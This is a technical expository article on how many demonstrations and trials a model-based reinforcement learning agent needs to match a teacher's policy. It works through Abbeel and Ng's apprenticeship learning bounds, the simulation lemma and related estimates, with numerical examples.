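# How many demonstrations and trials a learned model needs before its policies can be trusted against a teacher's

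## The teacher, the unknown system and the learned model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent, usually a computer program, acts on a system step by step and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Often nobody knows beforehand exactly how the system will respond. With an autonomous helicopter or a chemical plant, for example, engineers know what the controls are and what good operation looks like, but they cannot predict exactly how the aircraft will move or the reactor will behave when a control changes. The agent has to learn the response from data, and some of the experiments needed to collect it would wreck the machine. In apprenticeship learning, a teacher who can already do the task demonstrates it first, and the agent starts from the recordings.

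Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far such recordings can replace deliberate experiment. They were wary of experiment partly because their own helicopter project had its first crash while a human pilot was exploring the edges of the flight envelope, the range of conditions an aircraft can withstand. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which put too much strain on the rotor head, and the assembly disintegrated in mid-air. An algorithm built to seek out unfamiliar states would try much the same manoeuvres. Abbeel and Ng report that they had also run many dozens of policies that simply tried to fly well, and none of these ever deliberately jerked the helicopter about in that way. This evidence comes from a single project and concerns only one kind of accident.

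### States, actions and utility

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, $(S, A, T, H, D, R)$. $S$ is the set of states, each of which describes the system at one moment, such as a helicopter's position, orientation and velocities. $A$ is the set of actions. $T$ is the set of transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $D$ is the probability distribution of the start state, and $R$ assigns each state a reward between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$.

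A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. One run of a policy on the real system, from a start state to the horizon, is a trial. The teacher's policy is $\pi_T$, and a demonstration is a trial that the teacher runs, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The utility of a policy is the reward it collects per trial on average,

$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t)\right].$$

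(The sum has $H+1$ terms, so its upper bound is $(H+1)R_{\max}$. Abbeel and Ng use $HR_{\max}$, which is nearly the same for long trials.) The agent aims to find a policy whose utility is at least close to $U(\pi_T)$. Abbeel and Ng do not assume that $\pi_T$ is a good policy, so the teacher need not be an expert.

In their setting the agent has all of this except the dynamics, $T$, which in practice are usually the hardest part to specify. The states and actions are physical properties of the machine, the reward and horizon come with the task, and the start distribution is either familiar or easy to estimate. Every trial starts from $D$ with an intact helicopter, so an agent that crashes loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. If the price of a damaged helicopter matters, the designer has to include it in the reward or count it separately.

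### Estimating the dynamics by counting

When the states and actions are finite in number, the agent can learn $T$ by counting. Each recorded step is a triple: a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the records contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those occasions on which $s'$ came next. The estimate is

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

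Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, because no other table of probabilities makes the recorded transitions more likely. The whole table is a dynamics model with $|S|^2|A|$ entries, or ten million for 1,000 states and ten actions.

Suppose the records show an action 40 times in some state, with 30 of those steps leading to state $x$ and 10 to state $y$. The table then gives $x$ a probability of 0.75, $y$ a probability of 0.25, and every other state zero. Some of those zeros may be wrong. A crash that follows the action 2% of the time has about a 45% chance of not appearing in 40 tries, in which case the model gives it zero probability. For a state and action that never occur together in the records, the formula gives 0/0, so the programmer has to supply a default, and any prediction that passes through that pair depends on that default.

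Because the data are random, no finite number of demonstrations can make a promise certain. Guarantees in this field therefore carry two tolerances. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent ends up with a policy $\pi$ such that

$$U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_T) - \alpha.$$

The accuracy $\alpha$ is the most utility the agent may lose relative to the teacher, and $\delta$ is the probability, over random demonstrations and trials, that the guarantee fails. The system is fixed, and the guarantee must hold for every system in the class under study. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of demonstrations or trials that suffices for a given $\alpha$ and $\delta$ or, in a lower bound, the number that every method needs.

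### Two ways to rate a policy

The plain way to find out how good a policy is is to run it several times and average the total rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives the number of runs. If $\bar X_n$ is the average over $n$ independent trials and each total lies between 0 and $B = HR_{\max}$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X_n - U(\pi)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

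Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives $n \ge \frac{B^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ as a sufficient number of trials. With 738 trials, the agent can measure a utility to within 5% of its largest possible value, with a 5% chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, or 2,952. Keeping the original error but making the chance of failure a hundred times smaller takes only 1,659. In most sample-complexity bounds, as in this one, reducing the error adds far more trials than reducing the chance of failure. Abbeel and Ng use the inequality with $\varepsilon = \alpha/16$. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $B$, that means $12{,}800\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ trials per policy.

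Averaging needs no model. The number of states does not enter the formula, and the dynamics can be arbitrary as long as the trials are independent. But averaging rates only the policy used in the trials. A system with 20 states and two actions has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, policies that pick a fixed action in each state. At 738 trials per policy, the agent would need about 774 million trials to rate them all, including many trials of terrible policies.

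The other way is to compute the utility in the fitted model. The calculation runs backwards from the horizon. At the last step, the value of a state is its reward, $V_H(s) = R(s)$. One step earlier, and so on back to the start,

$$V_t(s) = R(s) + \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

The model's rating of a policy, $\hat U(\pi)$, is the average of $V_0$ over the start distribution. If the agent takes the maximum over actions instead of the average, the same calculation produces the policy with the highest rating, called the exploitation policy. With 20 states, two actions and a horizon of 100, this takes roughly 80,000 multiplications and no real trials.

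The model can rate a policy that nobody has run because we can use every recorded transition from taking action $a$ in state $s$ to rate any policy that takes that action there, whichever policy produced the record. The rating is only as accurate as the table's entries for the state-action pairs the policy visits.

### Filling in the table on purpose

A learner can fill the gaps in a patchy table by exploring. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents an algorithm for this called E3, for Explicit Explore or Exploit. In an unfamiliar state, E3 takes whichever action it has tried least often there. After enough visits the state counts as known, meaning that its estimated transition probabilities are very likely close to the truth. E3 merges all the other states into a single absorbing state and computes two policies on this partial model. The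 exploitation policy earns the most reward inside the known part, and the exploration policy has the best chance of leaving it. Kearns and Singh proved that either some policy within the known part comes within $\alpha$ of the best achievable return, or some policy leaves the known part with probability at least $\alpha$ divided by the largest possible return, so at least one of the two computed policies is always worth running. Because the number of states is finite, exploration ends after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states, the horizon and the inverse tolerances.

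R-max, a simpler alternative proposed by Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) in *R-max*, merges the two calculations into one. Its model is complete from the start because every pair of state and action with too few visits leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The best policy in this model heads for unfamiliar pairs unless the familiar ones give nearly as much reward. Once a pair has had enough visits, the observed frequencies replace the imaginary outcome. With 100 states, runs of 100 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires more than $6 \times 10^{16}$ visits per pair. The theorem establishes that the number of steps needed is polynomial, but it should not be used to plan how many trials to run. The preprint of the E3 paper, Kearns and Singh (1998), *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, likewise says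 that its bounds are far too large to support an immediate claim of practical relevance.

For a helicopter, exploration is a bigger problem than the size of the bounds. The simplest version of E3 that doesn't need to know the best achievable return in advance explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything, and some of those states are crashes. The guarantees don't protect against crashing either. For systems in which the long-run return depends on where the agent starts, Kearns and Singh suggest comparing the agent's return with a policy's return from its worst start state. If a crash is a state that gives no reward from then on, that return is zero for every policy, so an agent that has crashed still meets the standard.

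With a teacher, an agent can aim to match $\pi_T$ instead of finding the best possible policy. This less ambitious goal lets it leave large parts of the system permanently unexplored, because it doesn't have to rule out the chance that something better lies in the states it has not visited. Abbeel and Ng show that, after enough demonstrations, such an agent can run only exploitation policies.

### Copying the teacher, or guessing the teacher's goals

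The most direct of the other uses for a demonstration is imitation by supervised learning, which trains a predictor to match the teacher's action in each recorded state. It needs neither a reward nor a dynamics model. Abbeel and Ng credit it with successes in a variety of applications, but note that it may require careful choice of the form the policy can take, and that as of 2005 it generally lacked strong performance guarantees. One difficulty is choosing actions in states the demonstrations don't cover. The crudest version, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) included among their comparison methods in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the teacher's action in any state where it has seen the teacher and acts at random everywhere else. Imitation also cannot work out that some other action would have earned more reward.

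That 2004 paper mainly addresses the reverse of the 2005 problem, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the reward. Its example is highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and much else. The two researchers were competent drivers but doubted that they could write this trade-off as a formula. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ measurable features of the state, and that the agent can learn about the weights only from the teacher's behaviour. The agent looks for a policy that accumulates about the same amount of each feature as the teacher does. If it succeeds, its utility is close to the teacher's whatever the weights are, so it need not recover the true reward.

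For rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, Abbeel and Ng showed that $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations suffice for an error of $\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of features. Their test problem, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, had 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. To come within 10 units of the teacher, on a scale where no utility exceeds 100, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations at $\delta = 0.05$. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, because the agent already knows the dynamics and uses the demonstrations only to estimate $k$ averages. If the dynamics are unknown, the demonstrations must provide the data to estimate a table of transition probabilities.

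### The two errors that matter

Suppose, then, that the agent has fitted a model and picked the policy $\hat\pi$ that the model rates best. The teacher's policy was among the candidates, so $\hat U(\hat\pi) \ge \hat U(\pi_T)$. Suppose also that the model underrates the teacher by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and overrates the chosen policy by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Then

$$U(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat U(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; \hat U(\pi_T) - \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; U(\pi_T) - \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

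If the two errors add up to no more than $\alpha$, the agent has matched the teacher. The opposite errors do not weaken this argument. Overrating the teacher only raises the standard that $\hat\pi$ must meet. If the model underrates another policy, the agent may miss an improvement on the teacher, but this cannot make the agent worse than the teacher.

Demonstrations reduce $\varepsilon_1$ directly, since they consist of the states and actions that the teacher's policy visits. They do much less to reduce $\varepsilon_2$. Suppose the teacher once slipped and took an unusual action that succeeds one time in ten, and it happened to succeed. The table gives that action a success probability of 1, so a policy built around it is rated far too highly. Searching for the best-rated policy makes the problem worse, because when many policies have faulty ratings, the top-rated one tends to be overrated.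 If the teacher rarely slips, more demonstrations correct this only slowly, whereas a few trials of the overrated policy would expose the error, though those trials have a cost.

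## How errors in the model become errors in predicted utility

The errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are errors in utility, but the agent's records only improve a table of transition probabilities. To work out how many records the agent needs, we have to know how accurate the table must be for the predicted utilities to be accurate. We get this from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh originally proved for E3. Abbeel and Ng use a simpler version.

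### The statement

The lemma measures the model's accuracy at a state-action pair by the variation distance between the real and the modelled distribution of the next state,

$$d_{\text{var}}(P,\hat P)=\frac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

If an action leads to $x$ with probability 0.70 and to $y$ with probability 0.30, but the model's table lists 0.75 and 0.25, the variation distance between the two distributions is 0.05. This is the share of probability the model has misplaced, and the remaining 0.95 is the overlap. If a quantity lies between 0 and $B$, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most $B$ times the variation distance.

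Take a policy $\pi$ and a set $G$ of state-action pairs. Suppose that the model is within variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every pair in $G$, and that a trial of $\pi$ on the real system stays inside $G$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Then

$$|U(\pi)-\hat U(\pi)|\;\le\; H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}+\eta H R_{\max}.$$

The policy $\pi$ need not be good, and the model can be arbitrarily wrong outside $G$ as long as $\pi$ rarely goes there.

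### The proof

We first suppose that $G$ contains every pair. For a fixed step $t$, we start with a run whose $t$ transitions all come from the real system. We then replace these with modelled transitions one at a time, from last to first, until the whole run takes place in the model. The agent follows $\pi$ throughout.

Before a single replaced transition, the old and new runs both use the real system, so their states have the same distribution. At that transition, the next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair, and so by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Afterwards, both runs follow the same modelled transitions. The distance between their distributions cannot grow, because any probability they share moves to the same states in both. One replacement therefore shifts the distribution of the state at step $t$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and all $t$ replacements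 shift it by at most $t\varepsilon$.

The expected reward at step $t$ is then wrong by at most $t\varepsilon R_{\max}$. Adding up the steps of a trial gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}t\,\varepsilon R_{\max}=\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon R_{\max}\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon R_{\max}.$$

The horizon appears squared because the model can get any of the $H$ transitions wrong, and each mistake can affect all the rewards that follow it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) covers the case where only the final state is rewarded, with a score between 0 and 1. There is then only one reward to predict, so errors in the dynamics add at most $\min\{1,H\varepsilon\}$ to the error in predicted utility.

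Now suppose $G$ omits some pairs. Add an extra state to both systems, and move a trial there permanently as soon as it uses a pair outside $G$. The altered systems differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair, so the argument above applies to them whatever the reward in the extra state. First set that reward to $R_{\max}$. The utility of $\pi$ in the altered model is then at least $\hat U(\pi)$. Its utility in the altered real system is at most $U(\pi) + \eta HR_{\max}$, because at most a fraction $\eta$ of trials reach the extra state and each of them gains at most $HR_{\max}$. So $\hat U(\pi)$ exceeds $U(\pi)$ by no more than the lemma allows. Setting the reward in the extra state to zero instead gives the same limit on how far $\hat U(\pi)$ can fall below $U(\pi)$.

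### A model with a small leak

With $H=10$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0$, the lemma allows an error of 1, on a scale where the largest possible utility is 11. An example shows how much of that can really occur. The real system has a state that pays 1 at every step and never lets the agent out. The model agrees, except that at each step it leaks with probability 0.01 into a state that pays nothing for the rest of the trial. The real utility is 11. The model's rating is

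$$\sum_{t=0}^{10}0.99^t=\frac{1-0.99^{11}}{0.01}\approx 10.47,$$

so the error is about 0.53. If the real system leaks and the model does not, the model overrates the policy by the same amount. A counted table that has missed a rare crash makes this kind of error.

The next table repeats the calculation for longer trials, with the same $\varepsilon$.

| Horizon $H$ | Lemma's bound, $H^2\varepsilon$ | Sum from the proof, $\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\varepsilon$ | Error of the leaking model |
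|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,005 | 901 |

The error almost quadruples between 10 and 20 steps, so it does grow roughly as $H^2$ over that range. The growth slows once $H\varepsilon$ is no longer small, because most of the modelled probability has already been lost. The bound continues to add new losses until it exceeds the largest utility the system can produce.

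Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting. They track the overlap of the two state distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of it, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ remains, and the distance is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ instead of $t\varepsilon$. Summing over a trial gives, in the notation used here,

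$$|U(\pi)-\hat U(\pi)|\le R_{\max}\left[H+1-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{\varepsilon}\right].$$

The right-hand side is exactly the error of the leaking model, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the system. For rewards discounted by 0.99 per step and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the older formula allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, and Lobel and Parr's bound allows 49.7, which is still too large to be much use in choosing a policy. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the guarantee to be useful, the new bound and the sum from the proof nearly coincide, and Lobel and Parr show that the older formula is the best possible linear approximation to theirs. Their result mainly establishes that the bound must keep its dependence on the squared horizon.

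The original lemma was far more demanding. Kearns and Singh required every entry of the table to be accurate to the order of $(\Delta/(NTG))^2$, where $\Delta$ is the error allowed in the return, $N$ the number of states, $T$ the number of steps and $G$ the largest possible return. For 100 states, ten steps and an allowed error of 1, that is about $10^{-8}$ up to a constant, while Abbeel and Ng's version requires a variation distance of 0.01. The difference comes from the proof, in which Kearns and Singh compared the probabilities of whole paths. A path's probability is a product, so every factor needs a small *relative* error. They set aside the rarest transitions, whose relative errors can be huge. If each entry is off by at most $\beta$ and transitions with probability below $\sqrt\beta$ count as rare, the remaining factors have relative errors of at most $\sqrt\beta$, which is why the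 required accuracy is a square. Lobel and Parr credit Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) with the change from single entries to whole distributions.

### Errors count where the policy goes

The replacement argument yields more than the lemma keeps. When we replace the transition at step $t$, the agent is in a state that the real system produced, and everything afterwards happens in the model. The replacement therefore changes the utility by the difference between two averages of the model's later value $\hat V_{t+1}$, one over the real next states and one over the modelled ones. Adding up all the replacements gives an exact equation:

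$$U(\pi)-\hat U(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-\hat P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\hat V_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

The expectation is over the pairs $(s_t,a_t)$ that $\pi$ visits on the real system. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the simulation lemma as a decomposition of this kind, and as a key tool for comparing one policy's value in the true system and in an estimate of it. Since $\hat V_{t+1}$ lies between 0 and $(H-t)R_{\max}$, the equation implies

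$$|U(\pi)-\hat U(\pi)|\le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\text{var}}(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t))\big].$$

This averaged form weights each error by how often the policy visits the pair where it occurs. Suppose the model is completely wrong about one pair, at distance 1, and exact everywhere else. If the policy visits that pair in one trial in a hundred, and at most once per trial, the rating over ten steps is off by at most 0.1.

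If the model's error only moves probability between two states with the same later value, predicted utility doesn't change, because the corresponding terms in the equation cancel. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television showing static in the background. If a model leaves out the static, it predicts observations badly but still predicts every policy's utility correctly.

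The choice of distance matters for continuous states, because variation distance does not distinguish small misplacements from large ones. A deterministic model that misplaces a helicopter by a millimetre is at distance 1 from the truth, as is one that misplaces it by a kilometre. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures how far apart the real and predicted next states are. Its bound has separate terms for errors in the reward and in the dynamics, and it holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $L_f$ limits how much a unit change in state or action can alter the next state, and $L_\pi$ limits how much a unit change in state can alter the policy's action. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_f=1$, the condition requires $L_\pi$ to be below $1/9$, which is a strict limit for a controller that has to react to disturbances.

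The weights in the averaged form depend on the policy being evaluated. Suppose a teacher always takes action $a$, which keeps the system in the start state, where the reward is 0.5 per step. The demonstrations never contain action $b$, so the model uses the programmer's default, in which $b$ leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step from then on. In reality, $b$ crashes the system, and a crashed system receives no reward. Over ten steps, the model correctly predicts a utility of 5.5 for the teacher. For the policy that begins with $b$, it predicts 10.5, but the real utility is 0.5. This error of 10 equals $HR_{\max}$, the most that one mistaken transition can cause.

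Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the same mismatch with a helicopter model fitted to data from near the desired flight path. The policy computed from the model drifts into states where the model is bad, and it flies poorly. They add that the search for a good policy tends to lead there, since a model with few data about a region may greatly underestimate its cost. (Later work expresses the mismatch between data and policy as a coverage coefficient.)

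### What a wrong rating implies

The simulation lemma implies that if a policy's predicted utility is badly wrong, the policy must sometimes visit poorly modelled state-action pairs. Abbeel and Ng apply this to policies that the model overrates by at least $\alpha/8$. In each trial, such a policy has probability at least $\alpha/(16HR_{\max})$ of visiting a pair where the variation distance is above $\alpha/(16H^2R_{\max})$. Otherwise the two terms of the lemma would add up to less than $\alpha/8$. Each such visit adds a record for a poorly modelled pair, and Abbeel and Ng use that to limit how many policies can fail.

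With $H=10$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=1$, a policy that the model overrates by 0.125 must reach a badly modelled pair in at least one trial in 160. A pair counts as badly modelled here if its distance is above 0.000625, which is an extremely low threshold. For an action with two equally likely outcomes, the typical error of a counted frequency falls to that level only after about 400,000 tries. In practice nearly every pair with random outcomes would qualify, so the result is little help in finding the important mistake.

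The averaged form is more informative when the misjudgement is large. If a rating is off by $\Delta$, the variation distances along a trial must add up, on average, to at least $\Delta/(HR_{\max})$. If the same model overrates a policy by 5, the distances must total at least 0.5 per trial on average, as they would if the policy had an even chance of meeting a pair that the model has completely wrong. The converse does not hold, because a policy can visit badly modelled pairs often and still be rated accurately if the errors cancel or don't affect the reward.

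### Which training losses control the error

An agent cannot compute the variation distance from its records, because each record contains one next state and not the distribution it came from. Ross and Bagnell therefore bound it by quantities that an agent can minimize from samples. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P/\hat P)$ over real outcomes. Maximum-likelihood estimation amounts to minimizing an estimate of this divergence. The average variation distance is at most the square root of half the average divergence, so guaranteeing an average variation distance of 0.01 through this bound requires an average divergence of at most 0.0002. For deterministic models of a system with finitely many states, the average variation distance equals the rate at which the model predicts the wrong next state.

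The divergence is infinite when the model gives probability zero to an outcome that can happen. If the counted table misses a crash of probability 0.02, the square-root bound is therefore useless, even though the variation distance can be as small as 0.02. Bounds for maximum likelihood itself avoid this problem. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives one for a finite set of candidate models $\mathfrak M$ that contains the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared variation distance of the best-fitting candidate, averaged over the data distribution, is at most $2\ln(|\mathfrak M|/\delta)/n$ after $n$ transitions. With a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, about 336,000 transitions bring the average distance down to 0.01.

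*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) uses a bound of the same shape for whole trajectories, where $n$ counts trials and the error is measured by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total reward depends only on the trajectory, so if the model gets the distribution of whole trajectories nearly right, no step-by-step errors remain to accumulate. But both bounds hold on average over the policies that generated the data. They carry over to the teacher's policy when the teacher supplied the records, but by themselves they don't limit the error for a policy that visits different states.

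Dann and colleagues conclude that average predictive accuracy is the wrong goal when an optimizer will search the model for weaknesses. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one transition that a policy can learn to exploit repeatedly. They propose choosing the model whose worst rating error over all policies is smallest. Searching for that model directly takes too much computation, so they train a second network, the critic, to find where real and simulated transitions differ, and they collect more data there.

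The first experiment used five simulated control tasks, with initial data that under-represented difficult regions such as ground contact and joint limits. Compared with maximum likelihood, the proposed method cut the prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. In the second experiment, each method learned a simulator from a million steps on the real task (itself a simulation), and a new policy was then trained only in that simulator. Policies trained with the proposed method came close to the best achievable reward in all four tasks, while those trained with maximum likelihood failed in three.

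These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because the methods also trained on different data. In the first experiment, the maximum-likelihood model had only the biased initial data, while the rival method gathered new samples in the regions where its model was weak. In the second, the baseline collected data by seeking high reward, and the other method by seeking high model error. Much of the gain may therefore come from better data. Collecting such data also means seeking out the pairs that the model predicts worst, which on a real helicopter would raise the same objection as E3.

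## How many demonstrations make the model accurate for the teacher's policy

Demonstrations reduce $\varepsilon_1$, the amount by which the model underrates the teacher. For systems with finitely many states and actions, Abbeel and Ng worked out a number that is enough:

$$N_T\;\ge\;\frac{4096\,|S|^3|A|H^5R_{\max}^3}{\alpha^3}\,\ln\frac{32H^2R_{\max}|S|^3|A|}{\delta\alpha}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model and every later model the agent fits then estimate the utility of the teacher's policy to within $\alpha/8$. The tolerance is only $\alpha/8$ because other errors also count toward the total allowance of $\alpha$.

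For a very small system with ten states, two actions, ten steps, $R_{\max}=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is $8.2\times10^{11}$ and the logarithm is 18.7. The formula therefore requires about $1.5\times10^{13}$ demonstrations, which would take nearly half a million years at one per second.

### From visits to demonstrations

The proof works backwards from the simulation lemma and uses the same two thresholds as the argument about overrated policies. The model must be within variation distance $\varepsilon=\alpha/(16H^2R_{\max})$ of the truth at the pairs that matter, and at most a fraction $\eta=\alpha/(16HR_{\max})$ of the teacher's trials may visit any other pair. In the small system, $\varepsilon$ is 0.000625 and $\eta$ is 1 in 160.

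Some state-action pairs turn up too rarely for the model to learn them accurately from any practical number of demonstrations. A pair counts as frequent if the teacher visits it with probability at least $\eta/(|S||A|)$ per trial, which is 1 in 3,200 here. At most $|S||A|$ pairs fall below this threshold, so at most a fraction $\eta$ of the teacher's trials include any of them, and the proof still holds if the model is completely wrong about all of them.

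For each frequent pair, the agent needs enough visits to estimate the distribution of the next state. Lemma 4 in the paper covers a random outcome with $k$ possible values. If

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{k^2}{4\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k^2}{\delta'\varepsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta'$ the observed frequencies are within variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth after $N$ observations, and they stay there however many more arrive. Here $k=|S|$. Half of the failure probability goes to this step, divided among the pairs, so $\delta'=\delta/(2|S||A|)$. In the small system, each frequent pair needs about 1.2 billion visits.

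Lemma 2 converts visits into demonstrations. If an event has probability $\phi$ in each independent trial, then

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\phi}\left(a+\ln\frac{1}{\delta''}\right)$$

trials are enough to see it at least $a$ times with probability $1-\delta''$. On average $a/\phi$ trials would do, and the extra ones guard against bad luck. With $\phi=1/3200$, each required visit costs 6,400 demonstrations, for a total of $7.6\times10^{12}$. All the pairs collect their visits from the same demonstrations, so this number doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of pairs. In symbols the leading constant is 2,048. Abbeel and Ng double it, which more than covers the small term $\ln(1/\delta'')$.

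Two of the three factors of $|S|$ come from Lemma 4. The third, along with $|A|$, comes from dividing $\eta$ among all the pairs. Four factors of $H$ come from $1/\varepsilon^2$ and one from $1/\eta$. Two of the three factors of $1/\alpha$ also come from $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the third comes from $1/\eta$.

### Why the accuracy has to last

After the demonstrations, the agent runs its own policies and adds the records to its table. Some of those trials pass through the teacher's pairs and change the estimates there. The agent uses earlier data to choose its policies, so the later records are not independent of the earlier ones, and it isn't obvious that an accurate estimate stays accurate when they are added.

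They mostly do, because a policy affects when the agent visits a state-action pair but not the distribution of the next state. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is drawn independently from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, regardless of which policy led the agent there. We can picture a long list of draws for each pair, fixed in advance, with the policies determining only how far down the list the agent has read.

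The remaining danger is that the agent stops reading at an unlucky point. A guarantee for one sample size doesn't exclude this, since the estimate could be fine after 1,000 draws and poor after 1,300. Lemma 4 therefore covers all later sample sizes at once, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough to prove it. After $n$ draws, any one of the $k$ frequencies is off by $2\varepsilon/k$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-8n\varepsilon^2/k^2}$. If none of them is, the variation distance is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding up the failure probabilities over all $k$ frequencies and every $n\ge N$ gives a geometric series,

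$$\sum_{n=N}^{\infty}2k\,e^{-8n\varepsilon^2/k^2}=\frac{2k\,e^{-8N\varepsilon^2/k^2}}{1-e^{-8\varepsilon^2/k^2}},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The $N$ in Lemma 4 is large enough to push it below $\delta'$.

In the small system, the same inequality applied to a single sample size would require about 310 million visits per pair, so making the accuracy last increases the required visits by less than a factor of four.

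### Why the teacher's average reward is not enough

If the agent only wanted to know how good the teacher is, it could average the rewards in the demonstrations. For an error of $\alpha/8$ in the small system, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\frac{10^2}{2\times0.125^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05}\approx 11{,}805$$

demonstrations, about a billion times fewer than the bound for the model. The agent does compute this average, because it needs to know when it has matched the teacher. But it searches for policies in the model, and a correct average doesn't help if the model disagrees with it.

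Suppose the teacher performs a manoeuvre that earns 10 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and that it fails 2% of the time. The teacher's utility is then 9.8. After an unlucky run of records, the model estimates the chance of failure at 20% and predicts a utility of only 8 for the teacher's policy. It correctly predicts 8.5 for a cautious policy. The agent therefore runs the cautious policy and observes that its utility of 8.5 falls short of the teacher's 9.8. But the trials match the model's prediction for the cautious policy and add no records of the manoeuvre. The 20% estimate doesn't change, so the agent keeps picking the cautious policy.

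If the model rates the teacher correctly, this cannot happen. When the policy it rates highest falls short in a trial, the model must have overrated that policy, so the agent can learn from the failure. The agent doesn't need to calculate the teacher's rating or even know the teacher's policy as a formula, as long as the search covers all policies, including the teacher's.

### How much of the bound is slack

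Abbeel and Ng set out to show that the number of demonstrations is polynomial and did not try to find the smallest sufficient number. Much of the excess comes from requiring the same accuracy at every frequent state-action pair, including one the teacher visits in 1 trial out of 3,200. The averaged form of the simulation lemma instead weights the error at each pair by how often the teacher visits it.

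Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of visits to a pair per demonstration. After $N$ demonstrations the table has about $N\mu(s,a)$ records for the pair, and the average variation distance there is at most about $\frac12\sqrt{|S|/(N\mu(s,a))}$. Weighting by $\mu$, and using the fact that the visits add up to $H$ per trial, we get a total rating error of at most about

$$HR_{\max}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\cdot\frac12\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N\mu(s,a)}}\;\le\;\frac12|S|H^{3/2}R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{|A|}{N}}.$$

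Reaching an error of $\alpha/8$ then takes about $16|S|^2|A|H^3R_{\max}^2/\alpha^2$ demonstrations, or 3.2 million in the small system. This rough calculation controls only the average error, gives no failure probability, and assumes that the pairs that matter have plenty of records. It still lowers the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly five million, and the number now grows with the square of $1/\alpha$ instead of the cube.

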